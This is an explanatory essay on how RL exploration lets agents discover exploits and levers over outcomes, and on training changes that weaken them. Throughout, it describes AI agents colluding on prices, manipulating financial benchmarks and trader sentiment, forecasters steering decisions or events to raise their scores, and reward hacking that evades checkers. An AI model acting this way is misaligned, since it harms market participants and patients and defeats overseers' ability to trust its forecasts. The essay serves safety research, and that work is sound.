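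They also ran the search eight times without the curiosity signal, choosing at random among the surviving copies, and it never finished the first level. This is strong evidence that the signal helps the search make progress, but weaker evidence that it helps find bugs. The room with the bug exists in every level, so a search can come across it without finishing the first. Choosing at random may also have removed the preference for higher scores, in which case the test changed two things at once.

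Agents can also find exploits in other ways. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) trained agents with expert demonstrations, and some of them exploited a previously unreported bug to score up to 804,900 points. Demonstrations, like exploration, can bring an agent close enough to a bug to find it. In *First return, then explore* (2020), the policy-based version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards because losing a life carried no penalty, so the researchers ended the game at the first death.

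Ecoffet and colleagues likewise removed the routes that used the treasure room bug before training a neural network on the rest. This was sensible for measuring skill at the game, but their results therefore show only how readily a search finds an exploit, not how firmly later training would have established it in the network.

### Pricing agents and their rivals

A seller that sets prices repeatedly can influence its later profits, because its rivals may respond to its prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning agents compete in a simulated market where all sellers set prices at the same time. As *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) summarises, the agents could reach prices above the Nash equilibrium, the point where no seller can earn more by changing only its own price.

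Researchers disagree about what such agents have learned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, distinguish genuine collusion, where agents keep prices high by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts, from spurious collusion, where they have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. They note that prices sometimes rise even in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

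A small example shows why exploration matters to this dispute. Two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and one seller's profit per round is as follows.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 10 | 4 |
| Seller charges low | 12 | 6 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which charging the low price is defecting and gains 2 in the current round.

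Suppose that after any price cut, both sellers charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one. A cut then gains the seller 2 in the current round and loses it 4 in the next, so it is unprofitable if the seller values profit in the next round more than half as much as profit in this one. A seller that has learned this uses its price to influence its rival, much as a forecaster might use a note to influence ticket buyers.

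Prices can also stay high without any such influence. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes *spontaneous coupling*, in which the estimates of separate learners become linked by accident. If the learners are slow to discover the value of the low price, charging the high price together looks more attractive to each of them.

Suppose the two sellers' habits always match, and they favour the high price half the time and the low price the other half. Each also ignores its habit in a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds and picks a price at random, independently of the other. The probability that they charge the same price is then

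$$m=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

A seller that simply averages its past profits will record $4+6m$ for the high price and $12-6m$ for the low one.

| Share of random choices | Prices match | Average profit recorded for high | For low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 9.43 | 6.57 |
| 30% | 74.5% | 8.47 | 7.53 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 7.75 | 8.25 |

When 10% of choices are random, the seller has few records of cutting its price while its rival stayed high, so the high price looks much better than it is. The seller ranks the prices correctly only when more than about 42% of choices are random. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agent made a similar mistake, but it did so because its own actions tended to repeat. The table keeps the habits fixed, whereas real learners would change theirs as their estimates changed.

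The random choices also have to be independent. If both sellers picked the same random price in the same rounds, their prices would always match, and no amount of this exploration would correct the estimates.

### Whether more exploration lowers prices

Abada and Lambin (2023) studied learning algorithms that operate batteries. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, although they had no formal way to communicate. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than sophisticated strategy, could explain this. In their simulations, a regulator could sometimes restore good outcomes by requiring the algorithms to learn separately or by intervening while they learned.

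A study cited in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* supports this view, since its Q-learning agents did not collude if they made enough random choices. But the question is not settled. In their 2024 presentation *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov still listed both punishment strategies and biased estimates among the proposed explanations for collusion.

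The point at which agents stop exploring also matters. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning agents that experiment for a limited time, after which their prices stay fixed. It gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level persist.

Suppose both sellers in the example charge the high price and earn 10, while each still estimates that the low price would earn 6.57. If each new result moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest profit, a seller would have to undercut its rival ten times before its estimate for the low price passed 10. If exploration ends sooner, neither seller switches. The habit a learner keeps after a temporary bonus ends may therefore not be its best choice.

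Engineers may not choose the amount of exploration that would remove collusion. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) models two players who each choose how much their Q-learning agents explore. In every equilibrium, both players earn more than they would in the ordinary competitive equilibrium. Simulations in the paper's August 2026 version suggest that the players tend to choose more exploration than would maximize their joint profit. Competition between them therefore reduces the extra profit but doesn't eliminate it.

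These results don't mean that exploration would make a forecaster less likely to influence events. In spontaneous coupling, a seller wrongly records a benefit from raising its price, and independent random choices correct the error. But the concert note does sell tickets, so similar random choices would reveal its effect. Exploration's effect on genuine collusion is harder to predict. Sellers have to try cutting prices to learn that rivals punish cuts, but frequent random cuts would trigger punishments and make high prices less profitable.

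The evidence on pricing also comes from a narrow set of algorithms. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that most of these experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that sellers commonly use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* suggests that algorithms trained offline, on data collected beforehand, may be less likely to collude because their estimates can't become linked during learning.

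### Traders paid on a price they can move

Financial benchmarks are a closer parallel to forecasting because a trader can both profit from a published number and help determine it. A benchmark is a reference value, such as an average price, used to calculate payments on other contracts. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market in which one trader held contracts whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from that market's trades. The other traders followed simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark.

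Some versions of the manipulating trader also followed simple rules, while others learned their strategies by deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the trader's profit in the market but significantly increased its profit from the benchmark, at the expense of anyone holding the opposite side of its contracts. The study measured how manipulation affected the market, so it can't show whether more exploration would have made a learner discover manipulation sooner.

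A learner may need very little exploration to find this kind of lever. Suppose a trader gains $1 from its contracts for every share it buys, because each purchase raises the benchmark slightly. Buying also pushes up the price it pays, at a total cost of $0.005x^2$ dollars for $x$ shares. Its net gain is

$$x-0.005x^2.$$

Buying ten shares gains $9.50, and buying 100, the best choice, gains $50. Buying even one share gains nearly a dollar, so a learner that varies its trades slightly can find a small benefit and increase it step by step. The concert forecaster's search is harder because it gains nothing until it combines two changes.

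The simulated trader in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) resembles the concert forecaster more closely. It could use a language model to post messages that other traders read, and through deep reinforcement learning it learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of those posts. This shows that reward can teach an agent to influence simulated traders through text, but those traders were programmed to respond, and real readers might ignore the posts.

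The paper also describes earlier work on *spoofing*, in which a trader places misleading orders to make others think that demand has changed. A 2022 study by Byrd found that a sufficiently capable agent could discover spoofing while trying only to maximise profit, in a market where other traders watched the list of open orders.

A trader holding contracts gains only if the benchmark moves in one direction, but a forecaster rewarded by Brier score can gain from a push in either direction. This difference affects what exploration can find. If a random note happens to discourage ticket buyers, the forecaster can still improve its score by predicting that the concert won't sell out.

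## Training changes that keep exploration but weaken the lever

Less exploration makes an outcome lever harder to find. Engineers can instead keep exploration unchanged and stop the lever from affecting the event, remove the reward for using it, or keep the model from learning to use it more often.

### Training on outcomes that are already fixed

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues) used past events because they provide plentiful training data, but the choice is also a safeguard, since a forecaster can't influence events that are already over. The forecaster saw only news articles published before a chosen date. Every event resolved after the forecaster's original training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

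This method leaves exploration intact. The model sampled four lines of reasoning per question, and a bonus could have made them more varied without affecting any outcome. If ticket sales can't respond, the concert note combined with a 95% forecast earns 0.20 less on average than an honest 50%, so exploring that combination tends to make it less likely, unless the update divides by the group's standard deviation. A 50% forecast with a note earns as much as one without a note, so training wouldn't necessarily remove a habit of writing notes.

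Forecasting models can learn a good deal from past events. On 293 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model about seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. Turtel and colleagues did not train a comparable model on live events, so we can't tell from their results how much skill, if any, a model loses by training on past events instead.

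They also did not test what happens when a deployed model's forecasts change how readers act, and so change the outcomes that enter later training data. If engineers ask the model the same questions again and score its new answers, the outcomes are already fixed, and training pulls the forecasts towards what happened. But if they reinforce the published forecasts according to their scores, those scores depend partly on how readers reacted, and the influence term returns. Engineers may be tempted to do this because a forecasting service automatically accumulates records of its published forecasts and their scores.

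As described earlier, a model could learn a general aim of raising its score and pursue it after release by influencing outcomes. This could still happen if the outcomes used in training were fixed.

### Keeping live forecasts sealed

Past events to train on can run short, because each new model already knows the answers to many old questions. An engineer could instead train on live questions and keep every sampled forecast secret until the event resolves. The model could then vary its reasoning and stated probabilities as widely as the engineer liked, and nobody who could affect the event would see them. None of the studies described here tests this proposal.

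The seal would have to cover everything the model does before it answers. A forecaster that can post a comment or fill in a web form while researching can still reach the public, so it would need read-only tools. If the company also publishes a forecast on the same question, that forecast may change the outcome, but it does so equally for every sealed rollout. In the earlier worked case, a published forecast of 60% gives the event a 58% chance. Training then favours sealed forecasts near 58% and doesn't reward any rollout for having changed that chance.

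Sealing has a drawback when readers' reactions affect the outcome. Suppose a shortage has a 90% chance of happening if nobody expects it, but a public forecast of 90% would lead the government to act and cut the chance to 20%. A forecaster trained only with its forecasts sealed would learn to predict 90%, which would be far too high whenever someone published it.

### Moving learners between environments

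Some learners can't keep their outputs hidden. A news recommender, for example, has to show people articles. For these cases, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which lets a learner influence its surroundings but gives the benefit to a different learner. They trained many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moved every learner to another copy after each step.

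In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a learner that cooperates gives up 0.5 now to gain 1 at the next step. With swapping, the next learner in that copy collects the 1 instead. If a share $c$ of the learners cooperate and their order is random, the average rewards are

$$\text{cooperators: } c-1, \qquad \text{defectors: } c-0.5.$$

Defectors now do better by 0.5 whatever the value of $c$, so selection favours the intended behaviour.

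Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. It also stopped Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation. The exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred as much as 20% of the time, possibly because copying makes neighbours alike in a small population. By the formula above, cooperating would again earn more reward than defecting if the share of cooperators who followed a cooperator were more than 50 percentage points higher than the share of defectors who did.

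When Krueger and colleagues combined swapping with selection in the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce how fast or how much the audience changed. Without selection, swapping mainly slowed learning. They consider the method unsuitable there because the copies start with the same audience, but their audiences drift apart, and a recommender that has adapted to one audience may do badly with another.

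A real forecaster would face a similar difficulty because there is only one world, and engineers could at best rotate models between cities or topics. Swapping would also not discourage the concert note, because the note improves the score of the same rollout. It could discourage influence that improves later scores, such as building an audience that makes next month's events easier to predict.

### Setting forecasters against each other

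*Joint Scoring Rules* takes away the reward for predictable events by paying each forecaster only for doing better than its rivals. With two forecasters, A and B, and the Brier reward, A's expected score is

$$S_A = (p_B-q)^2-(p_A-q)^2,$$

where $q$ is the event's true chance. The event's own uncertainty, $q(1-q)$, reduces both forecasters' rewards equally and cancels. A lever normally gains by shrinking that term, so making the event more certain no longer helps A unless it also makes A's forecast better than B's. Subtracting a group's mean reward has the same effect when all the rollouts share one real outcome.

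Hudson applies the rule to forecasts that guide a decision. In the earlier hospital example, patients have a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Suppose the hospital asks for a forecast under each option before choosing one. A single honest forecaster has an expected reward of −0.09 if the hospital withholds care and −0.16 if it provides it, because death at 90% is easier to predict than survival at 80%. The forecaster can therefore gain 0.07 by claiming that care would raise the risk to 95%, since the hospital then withholds care and never tests the claim.

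Now suppose there are two forecasters, and for each option the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If A claims 95% with care and B honestly says 20%, the hospital provides care, A loses 0.56 and B gains the same amount. If both make the false claim, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth, so that outcome isn't stable. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this arrangement, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the option it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this.

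Hudson also shows how to combine the contest between forecasters with exploration by the decision-maker. In earlier work, the decision-maker got honest forecasts for every option by choosing each one, even the terrible ones, with some probability. When forecasters compete, the decision-maker can randomise only among options it would be willing to take and still give them a strict incentive to forecast those options honestly.

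The experiments used a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson included each forecast's effect on the decision in the training gradient, so the model was trained on the influence term directly and didn't need exploration to find it. Without competition, the model became most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, because it steered the choice towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker got better results.

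A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer decisions. Hudson compared two forms of competition with removing the gradient through the decision, a stand-in for training only on historical data. Competition between identical copies did about as well as the stand-in, while competition between two slightly different versions of a model reduced the steering faster and further. This suggests that training on fixed outcomes may be better at preventing influence than at removing it once a model has learned it, at least in a setting this simple.

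The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If A's rival at the hospital had no information and always forecast 50%, A would score 0.16 when the hospital withheld care and 0.09 when it provided it, so the 0.07 incentive to prevent care would return. The method still worked when Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to vary the two versions' forecasts, but this is a mild test of unequal knowledge.

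The proofs also assume that forecasts affect the event only through the decision, but the concert note affects it independently of the decision. If A writes the note and forecasts 95% while B, unaware of the note, forecasts 50%, A gains 0.20, as much as it would without a rival. If B sees the note before answering and also forecasts 95%, A gains nothing. A contest would therefore protect against notes only if each forecaster could see what its rivals had written and judge its effect.

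### Auditing rewarded rollouts

Engineers who can't prevent influence or redirect its reward can try to stop the habit from growing. Moya and colleagues prove that the rewards alone aren't enough to do this reliably. Suppose an automatic checker accepts two kinds of answer, and one of them is a hack. Training should make the hack rarer, but the rewards are the same whichever kind it is, so any method that relies only on them makes the same update in both cases. Such a method can't guarantee that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers, even with more data from the same checker. It may still succeed on a particular task if the engineer knows something else about what makes an answer correct.

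A forecaster's training record can contain such extra information. If notes vary at random and each rollout has its own outcome, an engineer can compare ticket sales with and without the notes. Exploration could then help people detect the lever as well as help the model find it. The comparison would show that the notes affect sales, but the engineer would still have to decide whether that kind of influence is acceptable.

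Moya and colleagues' remedy is the *projected audit correction*, in which a reviewer checks some of the accepted answers. Let $g$ be the direction in the model's parameters that raises reward fastest, and $h$ the direction that makes hacks more common fastest, estimated from the audits. The correction adds

$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

to the ordinary update, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. The subtraction inside the brackets removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$, so the correction doesn't slow the growth in accepted answers. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

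They tested this on the digit-replacement task described earlier. Each run used 320 responses.

| Training | Average audits per run | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

A simpler correction that used $-h$ without the subtraction ended up about as accurate as the projected version, with 98.4% correct under full auditing. The projected version improved faster, with 85.0% correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

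Hacks made up 39% or 49% of the answers at the start, depending on the initial training, so the audits found examples immediately. A rare lever would be much harder to catch. If it appeared once in 10,000 rollouts and reviewers checked a quarter of all rollouts, they would see about one example in a run of 51,200. Once it had spread to 1% of rollouts, they would see about five in a single step of 2,048. Audits might miss the lever when the model first found it but still catch it before it became common.

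The projection could cause trouble for a forecaster, because the concert lever earns 0.20 more than an honest forecast. If those are the model's only two options, the direction that raises reward also makes the lever more common, so the projection removes the whole correction. The simpler version would still work if it lowered the lever's average reward by more than 0.20. With a quarter of rollouts audited, that means deducting more than 0.80 each time a reviewer finds the note.

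Reviewers would also need to look for both errors and influence on the outcome. Comparing the forecast with the outcome wouldn't expose the lever, because the concert usually sells out.

### Exploring less

Reducing exploration protects against a lever only if the lever's starting probability is within a certain range. The table shows the chance that a lever appears at least once in 51,200 rollouts, before and after a change that makes it one-tenth as likely.

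| Starting probability | Normal exploration | Lever ten times as rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 0.5% |

A lever that starts at one in 1,000 will almost certainly appear either way, although it may take longer to spread, as the rarer words did in Prime Intellect's runs. Reordering the training problems can also cause a delay, as it did for hacking in *SimHack*, and it doesn't require less varied sampling.

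The loss of capability from reducing exploration is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from maths. The exploration methods of Hu, Dai, Zhang and their colleagues typically raised accuracy there by about two to four percentage points, so giving them up would presumably lower accuracy by a similar amount. Less varied sampling would also make a forecaster less likely to discover useful habits that start out rare, such as checking how often similar events happened in the past. Capping curiosity rewards loses less capability but doesn't change the reward for using the lever. Lowering an entropy bonus after the model has found the lever can even make the model use it more.

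A KL penalty limits the lever by keeping the model close to a reference model. Moya and colleagues show that if the average divergence from the reference is $K$, the probability of hacks can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. The same limit applies to any other set of responses, including good forecasts that the reference model rarely gives. For the forecaster in *Future-as-Label*, the reference model was barely better than always predicting 50%, so a strong penalty could have prevented much of the improvement. The penalty can also increase hacking if training has already made the model more honest than the reference, because it pulls the model back toward the reference.

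All these settings give engineers only partial control, because a capable model might influence what it explores, such as by consistently avoiding certain actions during training.

If a lever already appears once in 1,000 rollouts, cutting exploration would reduce some capability and do little more than delay the model in learning to use the lever. Fixing or sealing the outcomes would remove the lever's advantage during training, no matter how often the model tried it.
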